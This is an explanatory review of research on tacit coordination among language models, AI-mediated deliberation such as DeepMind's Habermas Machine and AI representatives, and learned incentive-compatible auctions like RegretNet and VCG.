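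Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 301 people and 16 models to name a city, a colour, a positive number and nine other things. Some only had to give a valid answer, others would get a reward for matching an unknown partner, and the rest would get a reward for giving a different answer from their partner. The agreement rate is the chance that two answers drawn at random are the same. For example, if 60 per cent of answers are Paris, 30 per cent Tokyo and 10 per cent London, the rate is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01, or 46 per cent.

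| Pair | Any valid answer | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of a model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

The models were much better than people at matching. This could be because they reason well about what a partner will choose, or because they are so alike that they give the same answer anyway. The first column helps separate these explanations, since nobody in that condition had a reason to match. Two copies of a model still agreed 58 per cent of the time, well above the rate for people who were trying to match. Rewarding matches raised agreement by 14 percentage points for copies, 16 for different models and 17 for people. Most of the models' lead over people therefore comes from their similarity to each other.

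The models also did some reasoning. They answered "1" only about 6 per cent of the time when any positive number would do, but 79 per cent of the time when they had to match. Like Schelling's subjects, they had apparently identified an option that stands out, even though it isn't their usual answer.

Rewarding two copies of a model for giving different answers is a useful test because their similarity makes this harder. Two search teams that can't communicate should look in different valleys, but if they reason identically, they will look in the same one. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, failed this test. It agreed with its copy 92 per cent of the time with no reward, 92 per cent with a reward for matching, and 93 per cent with a reward for differing. Gemini 2.5 Pro did respond to the incentives, with agreement rates of 61, 85 and 12 per cent in the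 same three conditions. Models trained to reason were better than other models at differing but about equally good at matching.

Two copies of a perfect reasoner could still fail to give different answers if they always reasoned their way to the same obscure one. They can avoid this by choosing at random. Two players who each pick a month at random will differ 11 times in 12, whatever else they have in common. Language models are bad at choosing at random, but Ballestero and colleagues found that it helped to have a model list many valid answers and then choose one. Increasing the randomness of the model's output also helped, but it made matching answers harder.

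### Matching people

Similarity between models does not help them coordinate with people. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models the questions from two earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. One question asked players to choose the same prize as their partner from champagne, chocolate, money, nothing and a trophy. People overwhelmingly chose money, and two of them would match about 87 per cent of the time. The models most often chose chocolate, and their match rate was about 54 per cent. Another question offered the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. People favoured 2000, while many models chose 1979, the only prime number in the list.

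More reasoning did not help models coordinate. When Aharon and colleagues had GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, reason more, it often argued at length and then chose the first option in a randomly ordered list. Telling models that they and their partner were from Nottingham generally made them agree more, but could also mislead them. With this instruction and a lot of reasoning, GPT-oss-120B often chose the year 1978 because the local football club had won the league that year.

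Agreement among models shows only that they could coordinate with each other, so Aharon and colleagues also mixed answers from people and GPT-oss-120B. On an index where random choice scores 1, people in Nottingham scored about 2.2 when trying to match, and adding the model's answers lowered the score by 0.87. In an equal mixture, half of all pairs consist of a person and a model, and those pairs could have matched only about as often as chance, even if the model agreed with itself no more often than chance. Telling the model that it was from Nottingham reduced the loss to 0.49. These are rough figures from pooled answers, and nobody played live, but they suggest that a model can coordinate very well with other models and hardly at all with people.

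Models did better when the situation contained a clue to the solution. In another game, two players sit at different squares of a board scattered with disks. Each decides, without talking, who should get each disk. If they agree, that player receives its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. Giving each disk to the nearer player is an obvious solution. GPT-oss-120B, playing against recorded choices by students, had a joint score of about 61, compared with 51 for two students. A program that gave each disk to the nearer player did better still, scoring 66 or 76 depending on which side it played.

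The same group tried a more practical version with records of 65 missing hikers. They gave a language model a map of the area and the starting point of the search, and asked it to predict where the hiker was found. The best set of instructions about landmarks and human movement reduced the average error by only 11 metres. In the 36 cases where a hiker had ended up near a conspicuous feature, the error fell from 2,580 to 2,410 metres. But another model had selected those cases using the hikers' actual locations, so a search team could not identify them in advance.

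Telling a model who its partner is may not solve the problem. Ballestero and colleagues found that telling models they were playing with a person or with an identical copy made little difference to how often their answers matched, even though the information showed up clearly in the models' written reasoning.

### Conventions in groups of models

Groups of language models can form a convention without a precedent to follow. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired agents at random from a group of 24 copies of a model. Each agent in a pair chose one of ten letters, and both gained points if they matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent had a record of only its last five encounters and no information that it belonged to a group. With all four models they tried, the whole group eventually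 settled on one letter. Groups of up to 200 did the same.

Barrie and Törnberg objected that the models might only be reproducing what they had read about such experiments. In a *Reply* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that the literature doesn't specify which letter to choose. They also found that models given the description treat the game as having a single partner and advise sticking with whatever works first. If all the agents had followed that advice rigidly, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the group would have stayed divided. The reply convincingly shows that the agents must have adjusted to what they encountered, even if they recognized the kind of game.

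Similarity between agents still has a large effect on which convention a group adopts. In some groups, the agents showed no preference in their first choice, but certain letters became the convention more often than others because of how the agents interpreted their short histories. In one test with the letters M and Q, an agent that had failed with M and then with Q chose M next 85 per cent of the time. An agent that had failed with Q and then with M chose Q next only 45 per cent of the time. Every copy had the same slight bias, so repeated encounters amplified it until the whole group shared a convention. In Lewis's account, precedent depends on the parties noticing the same analogies, and copies of a model are unusually likely to do so.

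In Bin Tareaf's version, the agents were alike in an even simpler way, because at first they all saw the ten names in the same order. With five of the models, the agents matched on the first name on the list in each of the first 20 encounters. He initially concluded that the models were retrieving a convention without any negotiation. But when he gave each agent the names in its own random order, the same five models needed 75 to 129 encounters to agree, so some negotiation did take place, though far less than the roughly 2,000 encounters in a standard simulation of agents with no preferences. The five models still all ended up with the same name.

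Groups of different models can't rely on shared habits to the same extent. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports that in naming games mixing models from seven families, the stronger model's convention took over. Larger models stuck more firmly to the name most common in their memory, so the others gradually adopted it. This harms nobody when all the names are equally good. If the options favoured different parties, as in the game Bach or Stravinsky, the same process could favour whoever had the strongest model.

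## AI mediators on questions outside their training topics

GPT-oss-120B did hardly better than chance when it had to match people's choices without communicating. A mediator has an advantage because it can ask people what they think. Suppose five neighbours want to send their council a joint statement on a question they have never discussed, such as whether to lower the speed limit. This is a coordination problem because they all have to sign the same text, many texts would be acceptable, and each neighbour may prefer a different one. There is no record of which statement they would sign, but each can write down an opinion, and a system trained on other groups and questions may have learned how people's opinions relate to the statements they accept.

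### From opinions to a statement

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, built a system of this kind at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. It uses Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and works as follows:

1. Four or five people each get up to five minutes to write their own opinion on a question.
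2. The language model reads the question and the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements.
3. A reward model, which is a model trained on people's ratings to predict how they would rate something new, reads one person's opinion and one candidate. It gives a score for how likely that person is to agree, and repeats this for every person and every candidate.
4. A formula combines the scores for each candidate, and the system shows the group the candidate with the highest result.
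5. Each person rates the statement on two seven-point scales, one for agreement and one for quality.

The training ratings came from 1,524 people in the UK. Everyone rated each statement twice, and the researchers excluded the third of participants whose two ratings were too inconsistent. They fine-tuned the language model on statements rated as high quality, ignoring agreement at this stage so that the model would keep writing statements that took different positions.

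The reward model learned from 10,434 pairs of statements in which the same person had clearly agreed more with one than the other. If it gives the two statements scores of *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)). If the first scores one point higher, that chance is about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions fit the recorded preferences.

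The reward model is given the person's written opinion, so it has to predict whether someone who wrote that opinion would accept a given statement, not whether people in general like speed limits. That skill could plausibly carry over to a topic on which nobody has rated any statements.

### Whose agreement counts

The formula in step 4 is a social welfare function, which turns the scores of several people into one score for the group. Bakker and colleagues used a family of them:

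W(u₁, …, uₙ) = [(1/n) Σ uᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

Here *uᵢ* is person *i*'s predicted agreement, *n* is the number of people, and α sets how heavily the formula penalizes inequality. When α is 0, the result is the mean, the utilitarian extreme. As α grows without limit, the result approaches the lowest individual score, an extreme called Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for judging a society by how its worst-off members fare. At α = 1 the expression is undefined, and the *n*th root of the product of the scores replaces it. Stastny and colleagues compared the same three principles in the choice between Bach and Stravinsky.

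Suppose the reward model predicts these scores for three people and three statements:

| Statement | A | B | C | Mean | Root of product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all speed limits | 7 | 7 | 1 | **5.0** | 3.7 | 1 |
| Keep them, but enforce them strictly near schools | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4.7 | **4.5** | 3 |
| Ask the council to review them | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | **4** |

The mean selects the first statement, although C rejects it. The minimum selects the third, which nobody objects to or likes much. The choice of formula therefore looks like an important political decision.

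The choice of principle made no reliable difference in the experiments. Bakker and colleagues had the system select statements under all three principles, and none did best by its own standard. The only clear difference was that statements selected for their mean had higher minimum scores than those selected for their minimum, the reverse of what was intended. Bakker and colleagues suggest that statements with a high mean also tend to please the strongest dissenters. Another possible reason is that 16 candidates from one model, written from the same opinions, rarely differ as much as the three in the table. In theory, designers can use the formula to protect minorities, but the 2022 results don't show that it works.

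### The test on new topics

The researchers wrote 152 questions by hand and had Chinchilla generate 3,500 more in the same style, of which 2,922 passed a manual check. Many were closely related. One group of 25 concerned food taxes and included both "Should there be a tax on junk food?" and "Should we remove all tax on food and groceries?" If the researchers had chosen the test questions at random, the system would have trained on near-copies of them.

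They therefore had a program group the questions by topic and set aside whole topics. This gave 302 test questions from 14 topics that never appeared in training. Another 300 test questions were new but came from topics that had appeared in training. Every session had new participants, so the people were unfamiliar too.

In one comparison, each participant rated three statements from the system and the opinions of the three other people in the group, without knowing who had written what. The familiar topics had 189 participants and the new ones had 186. The table shows how often they agreed more with the system's statements, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

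| Comparison | Familiar topics | New topics |
|---|---|---|
| Average statement against average human opinion | 78% (75–80) | 76% (74–79) |
| Best-rated statement against best-rated human opinion | 65% (61–69) | 59.5% (56–63) |

Bakker and colleagues conclude that the system generalises "without apparent loss of performance". This fits the first row, where the two-point difference could easily be chance. But in the second row, the system's lead over an even 50 per cent shrank from 15 points to 9.5, a loss of more than a third. The published intervals imply that the true drop is probably between zero and 11 points. There were only 14 new topics, so a few unusually difficult ones could also account for some of the drop. The evidence is compatible with no loss, but a modest loss seems more likely.

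The second row is also the better test because a statement has to beat the best opinion, which the participant may share entirely. An average of three people's opinions will often include one that the participant rejects, so a moderate statement can beat the average without being especially good.

Comparisons with simpler systems support the more favourable reading. On familiar topics, groups preferred the full system's statements more than 70 per cent of the time over those of Chinchilla without fine-tuning, and the results on new topics were similar. The full system's statements were also rated higher than those of a version that wrote a single statement and skipped the reward model. In a statistical model of the ratings, its advantage was 0.12 on familiar topics and 0.26 on new ones. These estimates are too uncertain to show that the reward model helped more on new topics, but there is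 no sign that it stopped working there.

Including people's opinions clearly made them agree more with the system's statements. Bakker and colleagues tested this using cases where the system had left out one or two people's opinions without telling them. Those people agreed with the resulting statement less than the others did, by 0.47 points on the seven-point scale (interval 0.21 to 0.73), but rated its quality about the same. The difference is small enough to suggest that much of a statement's appeal came from sensible content that almost anyone would accept.

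Groups were divided on the original question about half the time. When they were divided on a familiar topic, the system found a statement that everybody at least somewhat agreed with in only 41 per cent of cases.

### The Habermas Machine

The human opinions used in 2022 were a weak comparison because people had written them to express their own views, not to win over the group. In follow-up work, DeepMind compared its system, the Habermas Machine, with human mediators and let participants respond to the first draft. The results appeared in *Science* as *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). The system is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people reach mutual understanding through discussion.

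Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it works. As before, people write private opinions, and a language model turns them into candidate statements. The reward model then predicts how each person would rank the candidates, and a voting rule picks the top ones. The rest of the process is new:

1. Participants rank the leading candidates themselves, and the system returns the winner to the group.
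2. Each person writes a critique of it.
3. The system writes revised statements using the original opinions, the first winner and the critiques.
4. Participants rank the revised statements and finally choose between the first winner and the revised one.

One question takes about 15 minutes.

Averaging scores treats one person's 7 as equal to another's, which is hard to justify, and rewards anyone who sounds more enthusiastic than they are. In the speed limit example, if C wrote so passionately about enforcement near schools that the reward model raised C's score for the second statement from 3 to 7, that statement's mean would rise to 6 and it would win. The Habermas Machine instead turns the scores into rankings and applies the Schulze method, which compares candidates in pairs. A candidate that beats every other by majority wins, and a further rule deals with cases where no candidate does.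 A and B both rank the first statement above the second, so the first wins two to one however passionately C writes.

The drawback of rankings is that they don't record how strongly C objects. They select the statement that C scored 1 out of 7, as the original mean did. A designer who wants to protect C would need a different voting rule or a way for C to respond, which is one purpose of the critiques.

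### What the 2024 experiments found

The study had 5,734 participants. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) reports that they preferred the machine's statements about 56 per cent of the time and the human mediators' 44 per cent. They also rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. The lead is modest and may not extend to experienced professionals, because the human mediators were people the researchers had asked to play the role. But the machine took seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes.

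Tessler and colleagues found that statements revised in response to critiques won more approval than first drafts, even after allowing for participants' extra time and effort. The first drafts reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, but the revised statements gave the minority more than its share, probably because people who dislike a draft have more to say about it. A designer might welcome this as protection for people like C, but it came from the process as a whole, and nobody had chosen it as a rule.

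Participants' views also moved closer together. In surveys afterwards, most participants said they felt they had influenced the result, and they almost never reported pressure to adopt a view. Convergence is harder to interpret than approval, because people may move towards a statement after learning from the others or simply because it is well written. The researchers found no link between bias in the statements and the direction in which participants changed their minds.

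The system had learned from 2,110 people recruited online, a group that underrepresented people over 65. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* reports that it worked equally well with a demographically representative sample of the UK. This is useful evidence about unfamiliar participants, since the sample differed somewhat from the training population.

The reward model needed fine-tuning as well as general pretraining. The fine-tuned Chinchilla model, by then rather old, predicted people's preferences better than a large, up-to-date language model without fine-tuning. In earlier experiments, a fine-tuned model with 1.4 billion parameters also beat the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla without fine-tuning about three times in four, although the smaller model had learned from data that the larger one helped to produce. Language models have improved a great deal since then, and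 a current one might well predict preferences without fine-tuning. In these experiments, though, the mediator could do without examples of the topic because it had thousands of examples of people agreeing and disagreeing about other topics.

### What stayed familiar

The 14 new topics were new only in a limited sense. All the questions concerned British public policy and asked what "we" or the government should do. The researchers split the topics into two sets that were about equally varied. This made the test fair, but it also means they did not look for topics especially remote from the training set. Chinchilla's pretraining data presumably included plenty about the test topics.

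The manual check also made the questions easier by removing those that required technical knowledge, might provoke extreme views, or concerned decisions for other countries. A dispute over how two regions should share a river could meet all three criteria for removal.

The participants were anonymous strangers, paid to take part in groups of no more than five. The statements they approved had no consequences, so they had little reason to bargain hard or worry about whether the others would do their part. People who have to live with a decision may be much less willing to accept a vague phrase. Approving a statement also settles less than coordinating does. "We should enforce speed limits near schools" does not specify who will pay for the cameras, so two people can approve it while each expects the other to pay.

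A mediator that tries to please a thousand people may produce only a few bland sentences, and no person could easily check whether they reflect a thousand opinions. Tessler and colleagues propose working in stages. A thousand residents would form 100 tables of ten, and each table would agree on a statement. The system would then look for common ground among the statements of ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten results. Residents could read the text at each stage and see where a view had been dropped. The proposal is sensible but untested. A view held by one person at every table could be lost in the first stage, even though a tenth of the residents hold it.

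### Whether agreement is the right goal

Some political theorists object to making agreement the aim. Palomo Hernández's *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025) argues that the Habermas Machine puts too much weight on agreement, keeps participants in a private space, and limits them to producing and rating opinions. Volpe's *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* raises related doubts based on Habermas's own theory. In Zaghouani's summary, Habermas does not hold that discussion should be steered towards consensus, so a machine that optimises for consensus may conflict with the freedom that makes discussion worthwhile. *Computation and Deliberation*, an article in Communications of the ACM, similarly argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation.

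One of Bakker and colleagues' examples, which they picked at random from those where the group had disagreed, shows what worries the critics. Three people answered the question about speed limits. One wanted lower limits, to reduce pollution and deaths. Another thought the higher limits were fine but wanted some of the lower ones reduced. The third was mostly satisfied. The system's statement called the current limits appropriate, then recommended stricter enforcement near schools and more education about the effects of driving fast, including on fuel use and pollution. It mentioned everyone's concerns, but it rejected the first person's call for lower limits without the group having debated it.

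Tessler and colleagues reply that people can have common ground without shared conviction. It can consist of propositions they accept for the purpose of the discussion, or a statement such as "we agree on X but disagree on Y", which sets the agenda for the next meeting. People can also accept a result because they think the process was fair. Tessler and colleagues see the machine's statements as nonbinding proposals that people can amend or reject.

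This answers the objection better for AI mediation in general than for the system tested. The reward model predicts how much each person will agree, so a statement that describes a disagreement accurately will win only if people happen to like it more than a smooth compromise. To get accurate descriptions reliably, designers would have to ask participants a different question, such as whether the text describes their disagreement correctly, and train on the answers. That would require new ratings, though probably not on every topic.

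Zaghouani proposes adding a line to each statement that lists the conflicts it leaves unresolved, and letting participants challenge any clause that misrepresents them. To check whether a participant's opinion shaped a clause, the system would rewrite the clause without that opinion and see what changed. No one has yet tested these designs with real groups.

People who take part privately and never meet can't intimidate one another and may be more candid. But they also build no trust, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that a policy everyone supports in principle can fail without it. Many people may not want a machine in this role. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a discussion if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. That study did not examine what an AI mediator produces, so the reluctance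 might fade with experience.

### Participants who don't say what they think

A mediator that asks people questions to fill gaps in its knowledge depends on honest answers. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the Habermas Machine assumes its users are sincere, and that people who use it repeatedly may learn to manipulate it.

Rankings protect against one kind of exaggeration, as C's case shows, but they don't prevent exaggeration from influencing the candidates the system writes. Suppose one neighbour wants a limit of 40 miles an hour, another wants 30, and the system proposes the midpoint. If both are honest, it proposes 35. If the second neighbour claims to want 20, it proposes 30, which is what that neighbour actually wanted. The voting rule cannot undo this, because the candidates already reflect the false opinion. If critiques give dissenters extra influence, someone who is fairly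 satisfied with a draft may also gain by complaining about it.

Tessler and colleagues call for more research, including deliberate attempts to manipulate the system, ways of detecting insincere opinions, and aggregation rules that account for strategic behaviour. Economists have designed rules that make it in people's interest to report honestly, but mostly for reports much simpler than a paragraph of free text. Until someone tests the mediator with people who have something to gain by misrepresenting their opinions, its results apply only to groups acting in good faith.

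An AI mediator can misrepresent even honest participants if they express themselves poorly. Language models may be less accurate at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English, and no voting rule could detect the resulting distortion of the outcome. Tessler and colleagues suggest letting people see and correct the predictions made about them, and having the system ask further questions when its predictions are uncertain. Asking questions seems more promising for an unfamiliar topic because it requires no earlier data.

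### Sending an AI representative

All this still takes people's time. In 2026, several projects had AI agents take part in people's place. They build on *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025), which fine-tuned language models to stand in for particular people in a consensus-finding task and found the approach feasible. It considers a representative faithful if the group reaches the same outcome as it would have with the person taking part.

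In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) tried this on a public website. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes on their views, and joins discussions on its own when it judges that it knows enough about them. In each discussion, it writes an opinion, ranks the candidate statements and may add one of its own. The site uses the Schulze method to pick the winning statement, and updates the result whenever an agent joins or a user makes a correction. When the paper was written, the site had 159 agents, 140 discussions and 2,404 opinions.

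To check whether the agents' opinions were as varied as one would expect from different people, a program converted each opinion into a list of numbers and measured how similar the lists were. A score of 1 meant that two lists pointed in the same direction. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 when the agent first interviewed its user about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with "Technical safety governance is".

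Longer notes did not make the opinions more distinctive. Agents that users ran on their own systems, probably with a range of different models, produced opinions just as similar to one another (0.747). This is probably because an agent without specific information falls back on what language models usually say about a topic. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and users who completed one may have had more distinctive views to begin with, so the size of the interviews' effect is uncertain. But the result fits the earlier finding that models are much more alike than people are. General notes about a person seem to be a poor substitute for asking them about the new question.

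Similar agents will also agree too easily. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) replaced the people in recorded group discussions with language models and compared how often the human and model groups ended in full agreement. The models had to give a final answer, while a person who lost interest kept the last answer on record, which could skew the comparison. The main analysis therefore used only groups in which everyone had posted a message. Planners who use such simulated groups to predict whether a proposal will win consensus will probably be too optimistic.

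Low and colleagues also examined whether the winning statements were specific enough to act on. For ten discussions, two language models judged whether the winning statement or a plain summary by a single model better represented each agent. They also rated how ready the winning statement was to implement, from 1 to 5.

| Method | Judge | Better represents the agents than the summary | Ready to implement |
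|---|---|---|---|
| Agents write and rank statements | GPT-5.4 mini | 62% | 2.2 |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93% | 1.5 |
| One model writes, told to be specific | GPT-5.4 mini | 26% | 3.9 |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 2.9 |

Low and colleagues conclude that a statement can't be both highly representative and highly actionable, because naming who must do what by when gives people something to reject. The argument is persuasive, and it matches the worry about bland statements in large groups. But the evidence for it comes mostly from one of two judges, neither of them human. The other rated the specific statements as representing the agents almost as well. Nobody asked the users for their views.

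Users can correct anything their agent writes, but of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion on the site, only eight had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but many probably never looked. Correcting the agent's notes changes only future discussions. The user would have to find and fix each earlier opinion separately, so the most active agents leave the most errors uncorrected.

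Representing someone also gets harder during a discussion, because deliberation is supposed to change people's minds and the person being represented isn't there. The survey in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) asks participants how important it is that an agent changes its mind only when the person it represents would. An agent could hardly be sure of meeting that standard on an unfamiliar question without consulting the person again, which would use up some of the time it was meant to save.

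## Auctions and choice rules for participants never observed

The Habermas Machine relies on participants saying what they really think. Researchers in mechanism design, a branch of economics, look for rules under which no participant can gain by misreporting, a property called incentive compatibility. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' reports into an outcome and payments. For some goals, designers can write an incentive-compatible mechanism without knowing anything about the people who will use it, but for others they need data on what those people are likely to want.

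### A rule that needs no data

Suppose three parties have to choose between options A and B, and each reports what the options are worth to it in money.

| | Value of A | Value of B | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Party 2 | 0 | 20 | 15 |
| Party 3 | 0 | 15 | 10 |
| Total | 30 | 35 | 25 |

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule (VCG), named after three economists who developed it between 1961 and 1973, picks the option with the highest total value, which here is B. Each party then pays the amount by which its presence lowers the total value the others receive. Without party 2, A would win by 30 to 15 and the others would get 30. With party 2, B wins and the others get 15, so party 2 pays 15. Without party 3, A would win by 30 to 20, so party 3 pays 10. Party 1 pays nothing, because B wins with or without it.

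To see why honesty is each party's best report, write party *i*'s payoff as its value minus its payment:

vᵢ(x) − [Mᵢ − Σ bⱼ(x)] = [vᵢ(x) + Σ bⱼ(x)] − Mᵢ

Here *x* is the chosen option, *vᵢ* is the party's true value, the sum is over the other parties' reports *bⱼ*, and *Mᵢ* is the highest total the others could reach without party *i*. The party can't influence *Mᵢ*, so it wants the option that maximizes vᵢ(x) + Σ bⱼ(x). VCG picks that option if the party reports its true value.

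A party therefore gains nothing by lying. If party 2 claimed that B was worth only 10, A would win and party 2 would lose its net gain of 5. If it claimed 1,000, B would still win and party 2 would still pay 15. If party 1 claimed that A was worth 40, A would win, but party 1 would pay 35 for an outcome it values at 30.

The argument holds whatever the other parties value or report, so each party can choose its best report without predicting the others. This removes the usual difficulty of coordinating without precedent. The designer also needs no past data.

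However, parties 2 and 3 can defeat the rule together. If each claims that B is worth 31, B wins by 62 to 30. B would still win without party 2's claim, so party 2 pays nothing, and the same is true of party 3. Neither has a reason to back out. This would work even if B were worth only 1 to each of them, and the group would then get a total value of 2 instead of 30.

The plan is risky because the conspirators need a fair idea of party 1's value, and strangers meeting for the first time may not have one. If A were worth 50 to party 1, B would still win, but parties 2 and 3 would each pay 19 (50 − 31), more than B is worth to party 3.

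VCG also requires the parties to be able to put a price on each option and pay. The payment of 25 has to leave the group, because parties who expected to get some of it back might change their reports.

### Why revenue is different

VCG maximises total value. Maximising revenue is harder, even with a single buyer. Suppose the buyer's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. VCG would give the item away, since the sale harms nobody else. At a price of *p*, the buyer accepts with probability 1 − *p*, so the seller earns *p*(1 − *p*) on average. The best price is 0.5, which earns 0.25 on average.

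If buyers' values in fact run only from 0 to 0.4, a seller who charges 0.5 sells nothing. Charging 0.2 would produce a sale half the time and earn 0.1 on average. The seller can't discover the range of values by reasoning about incentives, because it is a fact about the buyers.

The same is true when several bidders compete for an item. *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (Hartline, 2026) gives the example of bidders whose values are uniform from 0 to 1. Revenue is highest in a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, with a minimum price of 0.5. If values run from 0 to 100, the minimum has to be 50. For most goals other than total value, the best rule depends on how the values are distributed. Hartline points out that total value is the exception, because one rule is best for every possible set of values.

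### How RegretNet learns an auction

In 1981, the economist Roger Myerson worked out the revenue-maximising auction for one item, assuming the seller knows the distribution of bidders' values. Nearly four decades later, nobody had a general solution even for two bidders and two items. In *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (2019), Dütting, Feng and colleagues trained neural networks to search for one.

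Their system, RegretNet, has two networks that both take the bids as input. The allocation network gives the probability that each bidder receives each item, with a dummy bidder to take anything left unsold. The payment network gives each bidder a fraction between 0 and 1, and the bidder pays that fraction of what they bid for their expected share. An honest bidder therefore never pays more than their expected share is worth to them.

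Nothing in this design makes honesty the best policy, so training has to encourage it. Dütting and colleagues measure the problem by regret, the most a bidder could gain by lying:

rgtᵢ = E[max over v′ of uᵢ(vᵢ; v′, v₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(vᵢ; vᵢ, v₋ᵢ)]

Here *uᵢ* is the value of what bidder *i* receives minus what the bidder pays, *vᵢ* are the bidder's true values, *v′* is any report the bidder could make instead, and *v₋ᵢ* are the other bidders' values. E is the average over values drawn from the distribution. If every bidder's regret is zero, nobody can gain by lying.

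Training repeats these steps:

1. The program draws 128 sets of bidders' values from the training sample.
2. For each bidder in each set, it takes a false report and improves it in 25 small steps, each in the direction that raises the bidder's payoff.
3. It calculates the revenue from honest bids and the regret from the lies it found.
4. It adjusts both networks to reduce −revenue + Σ λᵢ rgtᵢ + (ρ/2)(Σ rgtᵢ)², where the second and third terms are penalties for regret.
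5. After every 100 rounds, it raises each λᵢ by ρ times that bidder's regret, so the penalty keeps growing for as long as lying pays.

The training sample contained 640,000 sets of values but no auctions. Training scored each rule the networks produced on revenue and regret, much as Diplomacy's scoring system scored DORA's play. RegretNet can therefore learn an auction rule without precedents, but it still needs information about bidders' values.

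Dütting and colleagues checked the method on cases with one buyer and two items where economists had already proved which auction was best. Regret was below 0.001 in every case.

| Buyer's values | Highest possible revenue | RegretNet's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Both items uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.550 | 0.554 |
| One item uniform from 4 to 16, the other from 4 to 7 | 9.781 | 9.734 |
| Both items uniform from 2 to 3, buyer wants only one | 2.137 | 2.137 |

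In the first case, the best rule is to offer either item for two-thirds or both for about 0.86, and RegretNet's allocations closely matched it. Its revenue was slightly above the maximum for an auction that gives bidders no reason to lie, because its bidders could still gain a little by lying. With two bidders and two items, where nobody knew the best auction, RegretNet earned 0.878, compared with 0.862 for the best earlier method.

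The approach can also lead to new theory. Ravindranath, Jiang and Parkes (2026), in *Data Market Design through Deep Learning*, extended it to sellers of information, whose buyers may compete with one another. The learned rules reproduced all the known solutions, and one of them led the researchers to a new design, which they proved optimal.

### What the guarantee covers

A rule that works on its training sample might fail on new bidders. Dütting and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse it can do. If the sample contains *L* sets of values drawn from a distribution *F*, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

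average regret on F ≤ average regret in the sample + 2Δ_L + C√(log(1/δ)/L)

where *C* is a constant and Δ_L depends on the size of the networks. A similar limit applies to revenue. Apart from a slowly growing logarithm, Δ_L also shrinks as 1/√L, so halving the margin of error takes about four times as many samples.

Both sides of the inequality refer to the same *F*, so the guarantee covers only new draws from the distribution that supplied the training data, like a test on a random tenth of the rounds from a familiar game. A seller with data on a million past buyers could establish precisely that 0.5 was the best price for them, and still sell nothing at that price to a new group who all value the item at 0.4 or less.

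*Regularized Proportional Fairness Mechanism for Resource Allocation Without Money* (2025) gives a guarantee for a mechanism trained on one distribution and used on another, but the guarantee weakens as the distance between the two distributions grows. A designer who has never observed the new participants doesn't know that distance, so the result is of limited use in a first encounter.

The bound also takes for granted that the researchers found the most profitable lies when they measured regret. You, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret*, searched harder for lies in RegretNet and several successors. One was ALGnet, from Rahme, Jelassi and Weinberg (2020), in *Auction Learning as a Two-Player Game*, which trains a second network to find profitable lies. Another was RegretFormer, which Ivanov, Safiulin and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal-er Auctions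 through Attention*, designed to accept any number of bidders and items. These are the results for three bidders and ten items:

| System | Regret with its original search | Regret with the better search | Revenue if bidders are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 5.54 |
| ALGnet | 0.0016 | 0.0047 | 5.55 |
| RegretFormer | 0.0052 | 0.3658 | 6.18 |

RegretNet's original test started from 1,000 random lies for each set of values, while RegretFormer's started from one. RegretFormer's higher revenue probably came from charging honest bidders more than they would have paid by lying. Its revenue figure is a poor guide to what the auction would earn, because bidders who understood the rule would not bid honestly.

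### When the values change

Rahme and colleagues tested what happens when buyers' valuations change after training. They began with one buyer who valued each of two items between 0 and 1, then steadily raised the upper limit to 2. The highest possible revenue rose from 0.55 to 1.10. ALGnet adapted because it kept training on the new values as they came in, while RegretNet, trained only on the original values, did not. A seller can't train on new values this way before the first sale.

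A seller who kept charging the old best prices, two-thirds for one item and 0.86 for both, would earn about 0.76 once values ranged up to 2, or roughly 70 per cent of the maximum revenue. A fall in values could be much worse. If neither item was worth more than 0.4, the pair would be worth at most 0.8 and nobody would buy anything.

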